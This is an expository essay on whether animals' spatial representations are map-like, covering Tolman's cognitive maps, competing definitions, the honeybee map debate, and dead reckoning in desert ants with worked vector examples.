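# Testing whether an animal's spatial representation is map-like

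## What a cognitive map is, and why finding the way does not prove one

A cognitive map is a stored representation of many places and their spatial relations, which an animal can use to plan a path between any two of them. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats form such maps of the mazes they run in, and researchers have since looked for them in species including bees, pigeons, bats and people. They still disagree about which animals have one, partly because some experiments allow more than one explanation and partly because researchers define the term differently.

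Animals released at an unfamiliar spot often head for a home they cannot see, and this research tries to explain how. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, describes how experimenters released young Egyptian fruit bats at places the bats had never visited, and the bats frequently flew home in straight lines. A bat with a map could do this by recognising enough of the scene to locate itself on the map, then working out the course to its roost.

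The bat could also get home without a map. If a hill beside the roost shows above the horizon, it serves as a beacon, meaning a cue at the destination that the animal can detect from a distance, and the bat need only fly towards it. If the skyline at the release site looks much like the skyline at an orchard where the bat often feeds, flying in the direction that leads home from the orchard may be good enough. With or without a map, the recorded track would be the same straight line. Miller finds the bat data compelling but still thinks distant beacons could have guided some of the flights.

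Even without a map, an animal can reach a distant goal that it has never seen. According to Jeffery, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking the navigation toolbox*, biologists generally think that songbirds on their first migration inherit a compass direction and a flight duration, which together bring them to roughly the right wintering range. Young and experienced birds might fly much the same way if nobody moved them, but when displaced, a first-time migrant keeps to its compass direction, while an experienced bird changes course towards its usual destination.

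### Tolman and the stimulus-response psychologists

Tolman was arguing against a school of psychologists who explained maze learning by connections between stimuli and responses. A rat sees, smells or touches something, it turns left or right, and the connection between the two grows stronger or weaker with experience. Some of these psychologists thought that repetition strengthened the connection, others that food did, since it follows a correct turn sooner than a wrong one. On this account, a trained rat runs through a chain in which each turn brings it to the stimulus for the next. Tolman thought instead that the rat's brain used stimuli to build a tentative map of paths and surroundings, and that this map determined which way the rat went.

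His best evidence against the food theory was what he and his colleagues called latent learning. Blodgett, at Berkeley, ran hungry rats through a six-unit maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the start, and another found none there until the seventh day. The second group kept entering dead ends, but once food appeared their errors fell steeply, so they must have been learning the maze all along. Spence and Lippitt, at Iowa, let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty run a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. When the experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty, on the first trial the hungry ones tended to go left and the thirsty ones right.

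These results are evidence against the idea that food strengthens the tendency to make the turn that led to it, but they are much weaker evidence for a map. A rat in the Y-maze needs to remember only that left leads to food and right leads to water, which it can do without knowing where the food is relative to the water. Tolman conceded that latent learning does not show how wide a rat's map is.

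Tolman therefore distinguished strip maps from comprehensive maps. A rat with a strip map knows a single path to the goal. A rat with a comprehensive map knows a wider stretch of its surroundings, and can still choose well when its starting point moves or its usual path closes. The two rats behave alike until something changes, so the experimenter has to make a change to tell them apart. In the sunburst maze, Tolman and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered a fan of new ones. The rats most often chose a path that ended a few inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. In a follow-up, the rats started from the opposite side of the room and tended to pick paths that ran towards the correct side but missed the exact spot.

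Miller would not accept the sunburst result as evidence of a map today, because a beacon was visible above the target and the rats could have headed straight for it. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the result also replicates poorly.

Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, also had an explanation for flexible route choice. He supposed that an animal learns, over many runs, a family of movement sequences that begin at the same stimulus and end at the same goal, so if one is blocked, another can replace it. O'Keefe and Nadel later revived Tolman's idea and tied it to the hippocampus, a brain structure in which some cells fire only when a rat is at a particular place. They object that Hull never explained how the animal recognises a part of its surroundings that it has met before (O'Keefe and Nadel, 1979). Hull's account also seems unable to explain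 how an animal could take a path it has never run, which a map should make possible. His interpretation nonetheless dominated through the 1950s and 1960s, according to BrainFacts' *The hippocampus as a cognitive map*, until the rise of cognitive psychology brought Tolman back into favour.

### One term, two definitions

*Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* points out that Tolman did not define the term "cognitive map" in 1948, and later writers defined it in incompatible ways. In a 1996 literature review, the biologist Andrew Bennett separated two main definitions. Under the narrower one, which he found in Tolman and in O'Keefe and Nadel, a cognitive map is a memory of landmarks (recognisable features of the surroundings) powerful enough to allow novel shortcuts, which are direct paths the animal has never travelled between two places it knows. Under the broader one, which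 he took from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, a cognitive map is any representation of space that an animal holds. A representation is roughly an internal state that carries information about something in the world and that the animal uses to guide its behaviour.

A desert ant wanders about in search of food, then runs straight back to its nest. It can do this by adding up the distances and directions it has travelled, a method known as dead reckoning or path integration. Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, describe this ability as widely accepted in desert ants, honeybees and mammals. An ant that keeps track of its nest in this way represents space, so it has a cognitive map under the broad definition. Its return does not show that it has one under the narrow definition, because knowing where the nest is relative to itself is not enough to tell the ant how to get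 from one feeding place to another.

Whether Cruse and Wehner's model of insect navigation has a map depends on the definition. They built a memory system from artificial neural networks, using dead reckoning and a bank of separate landmark memories, and argued that insects can navigate with parts like these and no map. By a map they meant a global representation of the foraging area, of the kind that most researchers assume an animal needs for shortcuts. Under the broad definition, their system already has a map because it keeps track of where it is. By contrast, *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* defends the term "cognitive map" for the bee's memory of its landscape, partly because bees expect particular features in a landscape, generalise when what they see differs from what they learned, and decide between goals. A bee could in principle do all of that and still be unable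 to work out the course between two arbitrary places, so at least part of the dispute is about what the word "map" means.

The same confusion may explain why researchers who study behaviour argue over whether the map exists while neuroscientists do not, a difference Jacobs and Menzel (2014) observed in *Navigation outside of the box*. A neuroscientist who finds a cell that fires only in one corner of a room has found a representation of space, and under the broad definition that is enough to show that the animal has a cognitive map.

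Bennett's narrow definition leaves out much of what O'Keefe and Nadel claimed. They contrasted maps with routes. A route is a series of actions that the animal ties to landmarks, such as "go to the light" or "turn right at the corner". *The Map's Design*, a 2025 review, gives the example of a squirrel that reaches an apple tree by going from a brick house to a tin shed to a wooden fence, having learned that each landmark brings it closer. If the squirrel has to leave the tree another way, this sequence gives it no flexible means of getting back. An animal with a map can take any available path and head for places it cannot perceive, because its map connects places by their distances and directions.

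O'Keefe and Nadel's map is also allocentric, meaning that it locates things relative to the surroundings. An egocentric representation locates them relative to the animal's own body. O'Keefe and Nadel illustrate the difference with one red and one blue ball on a billiard table. The red ball is to the left of the blue for someone at one end of the table and to the right for the same person at the other end, so the balls' egocentric positions switch even though neither ball has moved on the table.

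Miller lists three criteria for a cognitive map that have since gained broad acceptance: it is metric (it preserves distances and directions), unitary (it combines several kinds of spatial information in a single representation), and allocentric. *New Approaches to 3D Vision* notes that O'Keefe and Nadel also held their framework to be innate. A shortcut experiment, however well controlled, could not establish that the framework is innate.

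Gallistel's later definition is much stricter than the one Bennett took from him. Gallistel (2017), in *Learning and Representation*, defines a map as a record of multiple locations in a common coordinate framework, from which the brain can compute the approximate distance and direction of any location from any other. An ant with only dead reckoning no longer qualifies as having a map. Jeffery and colleagues report that most investigators require at least a single coordinate system in which the animal can flexibly compute paths. But building the coordinate system into the definition rules out, by wording alone, the possibility that people plan their way through a city with a network of places that fits no single frame. It is better to use "cognitive map" for any stored representation of many places that is used to plan routes between them, and "metric map" for the kind with one coordinate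 frame. Experiments can then test whether a common frame exists.

Shortcuts need the same caution. *Navigating space and the developing mind*, a 2025 review, treats the idea that a shortcut amounts to a cognitive map as a misconception. It quotes O'Keefe and Nadel relaying a report that wolves in packs take shortcuts, split up and meet again beyond the range of howling, and return from any direction to the spot where they left their pups. The report's author thought this strongly implied a map. But a wolf could also return to its pups from any direction by dead reckoning, keeping track of its own travels, and old scent trails or a familiar ridge might explain some of the other behavior.

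### The mechanisms in competition

Five mechanisms recur in the attempts to explain journeys like these.

- Dead reckoning supplies a home vector, the direction and distance back to the start, which the animal updates as it moves.
- A stored vector is a direction and distance that the animal keeps in long-term memory and ties to a goal or to a place it recognises.
- In view matching, the animal steers by comparing what it sees now with views it remembers, without working out where it is.
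- A labelled graph consists of places joined by known paths, with rough local distances and angles that need not fit one coordinate frame.
- A metric map places all locations in one coordinate frame, so that the animal can compute the distance and direction between any two of them.

An animal can use several of these. Miller cites findings that chimpanzees and elephants follow fixed, learned routes at the edges of their ranges and move more flexibly in the core areas where they spend most of their time. Asking whether an elephant "has a map" would miss that difference. Miller complains that after some eight decades, researchers still most often ask whether maps exist, when they could ask which spatial relations an animal represents and how it acquires and uses them.

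### A hive, two feeders and a release site

We can compare the mechanisms in a single imagined landscape, which is flat and has a beehive, two feeding stations and a release site. All positions are in metres east and north of the hive.

| Place | East | North | The bee's experience of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0 | 0 | Home |
| Feeder A | 300 | 0 | Many flights to and from the hive |
| Feeder B | 0 | 400 | Many flights to and from the hive |
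| Release site R | 500 | 200 | No flight has ever started or ended here |

The bee has never flown between A and B, and it cannot see either feeder from the other. It arrives at A and finds the feeder empty. B lies 300 m to the west and 400 m to the north, so the direct flight is √(300² + 400²) = 500 m, on a heading about 37° west of north. Going by way of the hive would take 700 m. The bee has flown east from the hive and north from the hive, but neither flight was on the heading it now needs. To leave A in the right direction, what must the bee have stored about the two feeders, and what must it be able to do with that information?

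On another day an experimenter catches the bee, carries it to R in a dark box and releases it. The hive is now √(500² + 200²) ≈ 539 m away, about 22° south of west, and out of sight. Because the bee was carried to R, it has no outward flight to reverse. It may have flown over this ground before, and a few trees or a field edge may look familiar. What would the bee have to recognise at R, and what would it have to know about the thing it recognised, to set off towards the hive?

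## What would make an internal representation map-like

To fly straight from feeder A to feeder B, the bee needs information about where the two feeders lie and a way to turn it into a heading. Philosophers have tried to work out when such information amounts to a map, a question that Tolman left open. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, doubts that Tolman meant there was anything map-like inside the rat. On Delmore's reading, the map was a metaphor, and sometimes an actual diagram, for the causes that come between a stimulus and a response. Tolman closed the 1948 paper by tracing racism and war to "narrow" maps, which have nothing to do with getting through a maze, and he hardly mentioned maps in the remaining twelve years of his career. But he also wrote that something like a field map becomes established in the rat's brain, which doesn't fit well with the idea that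 the map was a diagram.

### Maps in a loose and a strict sense

*Animal navigation without mental representation* (van Woerkum, 2023) describes the philosopher Michael Rescorla's distinction between two senses of "cognitive map". In the loose sense, a cognitive map is any mental representation of geometric features of the surroundings, whether metric, such as distances and angles, or topological, such as which places connect. In the strict sense, it must also represent things using the same basic mechanisms as a paper map.

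The loose sense covers many kinds of representation, as does the broader of Bennett's two definitions. A labelled graph and a metric map both qualify, and arguably so does an ant's home vector. The strict sense also includes a requirement about the representation's format.

Many philosophers have modelled thought on language, and Elisabeth Camp warns in *Thinking with maps* (2007) that this can make them overlook other kinds of thought, including whatever ethologists mean when they credit rats and bees with cognitive maps. On her account, maps and sentences differ in how their parts combine. Grammar joins the words of a sentence, whereas the spatial arrangement of symbols on a map stands for the spatial arrangement of the things they represent.

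The sentences "Feeder A is 300 m east of the hive" and "Feeder B is 400 m north of the hive" don't include the distance from A to B, so someone has to calculate it. If we draw the hive and feeders to scale as dots on paper, we can measure that distance. If B moves, we move one dot, and its relations to all the other dots change with it. Some information is easier to put in a sentence than in a drawing, such as that feeder B is either north or west of the hive.

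It would be hard to tell from behaviour alone which format an animal's spatial representation has. A bee that stored a list of coordinates and did arithmetic on them could fly the same shortcuts as a bee with something like a paper map in its head. Navigation experiments therefore mostly provide evidence about what an animal represents and how it can use that information, and only indirectly about whether it has a map in the strict sense.

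### Structure that the animal uses

Both senses depend on some match between what is in the head and what is on the ground. Philosophers call this match a structural correspondence. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition. Take a set of internal states v with a relation V between them, and a set of things in the world with a relation H between them. There is a structural correspondence if some function f pairs each state with a thing so that, for any two states,

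V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

In words, two states stand in relation V exactly when the things they are paired with stand in relation H.

Suppose a bee's brain has one cell for the hive, one for feeder A and one for feeder B. The hive cell is strongly connected to each feeder cell, and the two feeder cells are weakly connected to each other. The feeders are 300 m and 400 m from the hive and 500 m from each other. Two cells are then strongly connected exactly when their places are less than 450 m apart, so the cells correspond to the places under these two relations.

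Anyone free to choose the pairing and the relations can find a correspondence like this between almost any two collections of the same size. Nicholas Shea's example is the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London, which match the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some pairing or other. Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, therefore argues that a correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system exploits it. This means that later processing must respond to the relation between the internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter for what the animal is trying to do.

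Suppose the bee steers entirely by two stored vectors, one for each feeder, and nothing in its brain responds to the strength of the connections between the cells for the hive, feeder A and feeder B. An experimenter could measure those connections to work out which places are close together, but rewiring them would not change how the bee flies. The cells therefore fail Shea's condition even though their connections match the layout. They would meet it if the bee, on finding feeder A empty, activated the cell for A and went to the place whose cell responded most. The bee would then go to the hive, but strengthening the connection between the two feeder cells enough could make it go to B instead.

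Shea thinks that rats meet the condition. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, and a rat that picked the shortest sequence of cells leading to food would be using those links as a stand-in for nearness on the ground. He thinks that the honeybee's waggle dance does not meet it. A forager dances in the hive to indicate the direction and distance of food, and similar dances indicate similar directions. But a bee that follows a dance decides where to fly from that dance alone, without comparing it with others, so it does not use the relation between dances.

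Artiga worries that "using structure" is still too easy a test. Some crickets have a cell in the ear that switches on when it picks up a bat's ultrasound. The cell's on and off states correspond to the presence and absence of ultrasound, and this correspondence lets the cricket escape bats. If the cricket is exploiting a structural correspondence, then so is a thermostat. Artiga considers a tighter version, in which the animal must use the relations between its states as well as the states themselves. Someone planning a trip from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances between dots on the map, whereas the cricket doesn't use any relation between on and off. He doubts that even the tighter version picks out a special class of representations, as its defenders want it to. It is still enough for studying navigation, because it separates a bee that relates its memories of A and B to each other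 from a bee that merely has both memories.

### Facts and instructions

Someone who is ill can use a road map to find the hospital, and someone with a train to catch can use the same map to find the station. If an animal's map is like this, its information about places should be separate from its motivation (its current needs and goals).

Many simpler states do not separate a description of how things are from an instruction about what to do. Ruth Millikan calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, an insect's memory of a tree might amount to "tree on the left, so bear right." Millikan has suggested that insects have only representations of this kind.

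Rescorla objected in 2013 that science supports a clean division between information and motivation in honeybees. Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, replies that this science comes mostly from one side of an ongoing dispute. Rescorla relied on work by Randolf Menzel, who believes honeybees have cognitive maps, and left out models such as Cruse and Wehner's, in which hunger or the urge to go home activates particular memories or gives them more weight. Dhein finds a similar problem in a 2017 paper by Knoll and Rey, who tentatively concluded that honeybees have full-blown representations and desert ants do not. They took their evidence about bees from researchers who defend cognitive maps and their evidence about ants from researchers who reject them.

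The dispute certainly was not over when Rescorla wrote. A year later, thirteen researchers, including Cheung and Collett, published a letter titled *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (2014). Dhein's objection means that Rescorla cannot claim the support of settled science. It does not show that Millikan is right about insects, because a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour without matching how the animal works.

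### How Wehner and Menzel came to disagree

Dhein finds that the two main research groups in the honeybee dispute largely agree on what a cognitive map would be, so he thinks the dispute does not come down to the two definitions of the term. On the pro-map view, the animal combines what it has learned about its surroundings into one store and consults that store when deciding where to go. On the anti-map view, the information stays in separate processes, each with its own task, such as dead reckoning or recognising a landmark. Each process generates a candidate movement, and the nervous system then weights and combines the candidates. In Rüdiger Wehner's phrase, insects know where to go but not where they are. Both groups think insects have representations, but they disagree about how insects use them.

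This seems right about Wehner and Menzel, but it would not settle an argument between either of them and someone who calls any representation of space a cognitive map.

Wehner and Menzel both earned their doctorates in Frankfurt in 1967 under Martin Lindauer, a former student of Karl von Frisch, who discovered the meaning of the honeybee's dance. Wehner's thesis was about how bees recognise patterns. He proposed that a bee stores something like a snapshot in the coordinates of its eye, then moves until its current view lines up with it. Menzel, whose thesis was about colour, found that his bees learned to associate some colours with food faster than others. Nothing about the eye explained the difference, so he looked for the cause deeper in the brain.

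In 1968 Wehner and Menzel went to Israel to work on honeybees, but the bees ignored their sugar water and went to a blossoming orange orchard next door. Wehner noticed some ants foraging alone and began experimenting on them instead. He spent much of his career on desert ants, while Menzel stayed with bees and studied how they learn.

In 1986, James Gould claimed that honeybees take novel shortcuts and must therefore have a map. Wehner and Menzel, who still agreed with each other in 1990, ran similar experiments and could not reproduce his results. They also argued that the results, even if sound, could be explained without a map. Menzel began to change his mind around 2000, after bees he had carried to unfamiliar places got home faster than he expected. By 2014, he and his colleagues fully endorsed the view that bees have a map. Wehner's group responded with models that reproduced Menzel's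 results without one.

Menzel accepts that the models fit but denies that they are simpler in the sense that matters, because nobody knows which arrangement is simpler for a bee's brain to build. He also points out that the models' numbers come from ants, which run over a few tens of metres and see the ground close up, while bees fly for kilometres and see it from above. Menzel worries less than Wehner about reading human solutions into animals and more about underrating small brains.

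Dhein traces these attitudes to two older schools, one that explained most insect behaviour by instinct and one that put learning first. This history helps explain why careful researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same flights, but it gives us no reason to prefer either one. To decide between them, we would need an experiment in which an animal with one integrated store would behave differently from an animal with several separate processes.

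### Could an animal navigate without representations?

Van Woerkum argues, against an assumption that Wehner and Menzel share, that animals can find their way without mental representations. He draws on the psychologist James J. Gibson, who thought that researchers underestimate how much information the surroundings offer to a moving animal. Gibson described a journey on land as a series of vistas, each the view from some stretch of ground. At a corner or hilltop, one vista gives way to the next, a change Gibson called a transition. An animal that has learned the order of the transitions can follow the path. Van Woerkum extends the idea to albatrosses, which he thinks cross the open ocean by smell without representing where they are going.

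Some experimental evidence supports the importance of transitions. The psychologist Harry Heft showed people films of a route and then had them walk it. People who had seen only the transitions did better than those who had seen only the vistas, and nearly as well as those who had seen both.

Van Woerkum also suspects that the idea of cognitive maps is anthropomorphic. He cites Heft's view that people think in maps because they grew up in cultures that make them. An albatross has had no such exposure to maps. But a cognitive map need not resemble a person's thoughts about a map. Schwartz and Fresco (2025), in *Mapping content*, argue that cognitive maps are non-conceptual, unlike beliefs and desires. If so, an animal could have a cognitive map without concepts such as "north" or "distance".

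Gibson also objected that a map inside the head would need someone to look at it. Shea's condition answers this objection, because no one has to look at the map as long as a later stage of processing responds to the relations between its parts and the animal's steering depends on the result.

The best reply to van Woerkum comes from dead reckoning, which Gallistel treats as evidence for representations in its own right. A homing desert ant can use the sun as a compass, but the direction and distance of the nest depend on the ant's outward path, so it must have kept some running record of that path. Heft's volunteers also had to retain something from the film to use it on the street. These records carry information about things out of view and guide behaviour, whether or not one calls them representations.

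Rescorla goes further and claims that many navigational feats are difficult or impossible to explain without at least a loose cognitive map. He cites fruit bats that found their way back from a crater far outside their usual range. This argument is weaker than the one from dead reckoning because it again requires ruling out beacons and other cues. Van Woerkum's warning about how rich an animal's surroundings are is useful here even to someone who believes in representations.

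### Four behavioural signatures

The criteria suggest four things to look for in an animal's behaviour.

If an animal combines what it knows into one store, it should be able to find a path between any two places it knows. A bee that knows its hive and ten feeders may have flown only the ten routes between the hive and each feeder, but the eleven places make 55 pairs. A single flight between two feeders is weak evidence, since a beacon might have guided the bee. Bennett's 1996 review, *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, concluded that no animal had conclusively passed a shortcut test because a simpler explanation was always available. The evidence is stronger if the experimenter picks the pairs and the animal succeeds on many of them.

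If an animal stores spatial information separately from its motivation, it should be able to choose between goals from the same place. At the release site R, a hungry bee should be able to head for a feeder and a bee with a full load for the hive. Researchers have tested a version of this with hungry and fed pigeons. However, an animal with two goals could do this with two separate memories, if hunger switched one on and the other off. This explanation becomes harder to defend as the number of goals and starting points grows, because the animal would need a separate instruction for each combination.

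An animal with a map should also be able to use a layout it learned without reward, because its record of where things are does not depend on whether it wanted them at the time. Suppose a bee passes a pond several times on its early flights without stopping to drink, then flies straight there from feeder A on the first hot day. This is latent learning again, but the task has to require knowledge of spatial relations, which the Y-maze does not. Even this result would not decide between Wehner and Menzel. As Dhein points out, researchers in Wehner's tradition can accept that insects learn without reward, but they object to the idea that insects gather their memories into a general map and plan from it.

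The last signature is that many paths change after the animal learns of one change. This follows from Shea's condition if several paths depend on the same stored relations. Suppose the experimenter moves feeder B 300 m east, so that it lies due north of A, and the bee discovers the new position on a flight from the hive. A bee with a metric map should then change its courses to B from other places without practice.

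| Starting point | Course to B before the move | Course to B after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 400 m, due north | 500 m, about 37° east of north |
| Feeder A | 500 m, about 37° west of north | 400 m, due north |
| Release site R | about 539 m, about 68° west of north | about 283 m, north-west |

A bee with a separate memory for each path would correct only its course from the hive. It would still set off from A on the old heading until it learned a new one.

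Blocking a path tests the same thing in an animal that knows its surroundings as a network of connected places. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not changes in environmental connectivity*, rats moved between four identical boxes through doors the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. The rats' behaviour showed that they knew which boxes were connected, but the cells that fired at particular places did not respond when the connections changed. The rats must have tracked the doors in some other way, perhaps in another part of the brain.

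## Dead reckoning and stored vectors

Even if the bee recognised no landmarks and could sense only how far and in which direction it had flown, it could still get back to its hive from feeder A. If it also remembered how far away feeder B was and in what direction, it could fly there directly. To judge whether a shortcut is evidence of a map, we therefore have to know how much an animal can do with distances and directions alone.

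### Keeping a running total

An animal that navigates by dead reckoning needs a compass, which gives its heading, and an odometer, which gives the distance it covers. We can break its journey into short steps, each with a length dᵢ and a heading θᵢ measured clockwise from north. The steps add up to the animal's position relative to its starting point. The home vector h points the opposite way, so it is the negative of the sum:

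h = −Σ dᵢ (sin θᵢ, cos θᵢ).

The first component is the distance east and the second the distance north.

Suppose an ant leaves its nest and walks 30 m east, then 40 m north. The steps are (30, 0) and (0, 40), so its home vector is (−30, −40). The nest is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m away, about 37° west of south. The ant needs only an up-to-date total, not a memory of its route, and this total takes up no more memory after a winding walk than after a straight one.

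If an experimenter now carries the ant 20 m east, its home vector stays the same because the ant takes no steps of its own. The ant still runs 50 m south-west and ends up 20 m east of the nest. An ant heading for something it could see or smell at the nest would correct for the move. *Ant Navigation*, a study of how ants use the home vector, therefore treats displacement to a place without familiar landmarks as the most conclusive evidence for dead reckoning.

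The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on North African salt pans with almost nothing to steer by, and it relies on its running total even when better information is available. When experimenters carry an ant from a feeder to its own nest entrance, it hurries away in the direction that would have led home from the feeder, even though it can smell the nest and its nestmates are rushing in and out (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024, *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*). Its total returns to zero only once it is inside the nest.

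### The sun and the clock

Desert ants take their heading mainly from the sky. According to *Path integration in a three-dimensional world*, they use the sun's compass bearing and the pattern of polarised light, and can also use a steady wind.

The sun is hard to use as a compass because its direction changes by about 15° an hour on average. An animal in the northern hemisphere that kept the sun on its left all day would gradually turn to the right. To hold a straight course, it needs an internal clock and a record of where the sun should be at each hour.

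If an experimenter resets an animal's internal clock, its sun compass goes wrong by a predictable angle. For example, if the clock is six hours slow and the animal wants to go north at noon, it treats the time as six in the morning. The sun should then be roughly in the east, so the animal keeps it on its right. But the sun is really in the south, so the animal walks east, about 90° off course. The exact angle depends on the latitude, the season and the time of day, because the sun's bearing does not change at a steady rate.

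A clock shift does not disrupt dead reckoning if the clock is wrong for the whole trip. An ant whose clock is six hours slow registers a walk to the east as a walk to the north. To get home it tries to walk south, but because of the same compass error it walks west and reaches the nest. The shift misleads an animal only if it stored a direction before the shift and follows it afterwards. Researchers have used clock shifts to test which directions displaced honeybees are following.

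### Ants on stilts

Ants could measure distance in several ways, such as by timing their walk, by the energy they use or by how fast the ground slides past their eyes. In *The Ant Odometer*, Wittlinger and colleagues (2006) tested whether ants register their steps. They trained desert ants to walk 10 m along a channel from the nest to a feeder, caught them there, and then fitted some with stilts made of pig bristles and cut the legs of others short. The ants then ran home along a parallel channel until they turned back and began searching for the nest.

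| Ants (25 in each group) | Legs altered at the feeder | Legs already altered on the way out |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |
| Normal legs | 10.20 m | |

An ant that takes the same number of steps home as it took to the feeder will go too far if its steps have become longer in between. If its legs were already longer on the way out, it should stop in the right place. The ants matched both predictions. Timing cannot explain the overshoot, because ants on stilts walked slightly slower than normal ants (0.29 against 0.31 m/s) and would have stopped a little short of 10 m if they had walked home for as long as they walked out.

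The size of the overshoot is harder to explain. In a separate group of ants, stilts lengthened the stride by only about 14%, which predicts a run of less than 12 m. Wittlinger and colleagues came close to the observed 15.30 m by assuming that the ants had walked at 0.48 m/s, since ants take longer strides when they walk faster. But only the fastest ants on stilts came near that speed, and the average was far below it. The stronger evidence for step counting is that the ants ran a normal distance once they had walked out and back on the same legs.

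Ants have a second odometer, which uses the movement of the ground across the eye, according to *Two distance memories in desert ants*. Honeybees measure the distance they fly in a similar way.

### How errors build up

Errors accumulate in dead reckoning because no external cue corrects them. If each step adds an independent random error, the typical total error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps double it. A constant error in heading grows faster, in proportion to distance. An ant whose home vector is 5° off misses by about 4 m on a 50 m run and by about 44 m on a 500 m run.

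Desert ants also make systematic errors. Those taking the same outward route tend to miss on the same side. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, manipulated outward routes and concluded that, unlike a human navigator, the ants do not compute a true vector sum. The formula above describes the problem, which the ants solve only approximately. Lee and Kim (2013), in *Neural population coding of movement direction for path integration*, report that the errors occurred on two-leg outward journeys and that Müller and Wehner's model, which tracks an angle and a distance, fits the errors well.

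These errors depend on the shape of the ant's outward journey, which suggests that the ant is working from a record of its own movements. If it found its nest by recognising where it was, that shape should make no difference. Vertebrates also make systematic errors after L-shaped journeys, according to *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*.

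Ants seem to allow for their own inaccuracy. An ant that has run the full length of its home vector without finding the nest searches in loops around that point, and *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* found that it searches more widely after a longer foraging trip. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* (2026) describes how ants cover the last stretch by using familiar views near the nest and then following the plume of carbon dioxide that drifts out of its entrance. They have to avoid following another colony's plume, because colonies attack each other.

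### A brain circuit that adds vectors

It may seem implausible that an insect does trigonometry, but a ring of neurons can add vectors without it. Give each cell in the ring a preferred compass direction θ. Whenever the animal moves a distance d on heading φ, each cell's activity changes by d·cos(θ − φ), so cells that prefer the current heading gain the most and cells that prefer the opposite heading lose the most. After the ant's walk of 30 m east and 40 m north, each cell's activity has changed by

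30·cos(θ − 90°) + 40·cos θ = 50·cos(θ − 37°).

The pattern around the ring is a single wave. Its peak is at 37° east of north and its height is 50, which together give the ant's position. The direction home is directly opposite the peak.

In 2017, Stone and colleagues published a model of dead reckoning in bees based on the anatomy of the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* (Patel, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes how neurons in this region represent the insect's current and desired headings as waves of activity. The circuit compares the two and steers the insect left or right. In the simulations of *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, the error was lowest with a ring of about 18 neurons and changed little with more.

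This makes vector addition in insects plausible. Whether an insect adds a particular pair of vectors is still a question for behavioural experiments.

### Flying a path for the first time

With dead reckoning alone an animal can only go home. To return to a good feeding place, it also has to remember where that place was. Collett, Collett and Wehner, in *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, reported that desert ants can do this. The ant recalls what its running total was at the food and compares it with the present total. If m is the stored vector from the nest to the food and p is the ant's current position, the course to steer is

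g = m − p.

When the ant leaves the nest, p is zero and it steers along m. If the wind blows it off course, p changes and so does the direction it steers.

The same subtraction gives our bee's course from one feeder to the other. The bee has flown from the hive to feeder A, so p = (300, 0), and the stored vector to feeder B is m = (0, 400). The difference is (−300, 400), the course we worked out earlier of 500 m at 37° west of north. The bee has never flown this path and has no record of any landmark along it.

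A bee could arrive at this result in two ways. It could subtract its stored vector to A from its stored vector to B, or it could subtract its current position from its stored vector to B without using its memory of A. As long as the bee flew to A itself, its current position is the vector to A, so both methods give the same answer.

### A network of competing memories

Cruse and Wehner designed their network to use only the current position. It stores a vector for each feeder and a compass direction for each familiar landmark on a route. A set of motivation units controls which memories are available. The units for going out and coming home inhibit each other, as do the units for feeder A and feeder B, so only one of each pair stays active.

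Each available memory supplies a heading and has a strength. The memories compete by strength, and usually only one determines the simulated animal's direction. A recognised landmark overrides dead reckoning, but its influence fades to nothing over the next 15 steps.

When the animal arrives at A and finds no food, the unit for A weakens and the unit for B takes over. The animal then walks until its running total matches the stored vector to B. This takes it straight from A to B, although the network cannot subtract one stored vector from another.

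The network also reproduces the flights of honeybees that experimenters caught at a feeder and released somewhere else. The simulated bee first flies the vector that would have taken it home from the feeder, then searches until it meets a landmark whose stored direction leads to the hive. But some real bees went to the feeder before going home, and to reproduce this Cruse and Wehner had to assume that the outbound and homebound units took turns. They admit they cannot explain why the outbound unit would be active in these bees. They also switched memories on by hand, without simulating how the animal learned them. The simulation shows that such a system can produce shortcuts, but it is not evidence that insects work this way.

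Voegeli and colleagues provide some of that evidence. They trained desert ants to visit two feeders in separate channels that left the nest at an angle of 45°. Feeder A was 4.5 m from the nest, feeder B was 5.7 m away, and the two were 4.1 m apart. The channel walls hid everything but a strip of sky. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B and two more to A. For the ant's next trip, the experimenters removed the food and opened a new channel at A that ran both towards B and away from it.

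Of 60 ants, 40 went towards B before their first U-turn. If ants had picked a side at random, a split at least this uneven would occur a little over 1% of the time. Of 17 ants that knew only feeder A, 8 went left first and 9 went right. The ants with two feeders began by searching around A, then gradually extended their search towards B.

The pattern of the ants' mistakes is even more informative, because a smell or any other cue at B's old position would not have produced it. An ant that sees only a strip of sky misreads its heading by an amount that depends on the time of day and the direction of the channel. The researchers calculated that B would seem to be between about 2.3 m and 5.7 m from A, depending on the hour and on whether B was to the left or right. The ants' searches peaked closer to these mistaken positions than to the true one. The ants had only two directions to choose from,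 so the experiment does not show how precisely they would aim in the open. Voegeli and colleagues believe the experiment is the first demonstration in any insect of a shortcut by dead reckoning alone.

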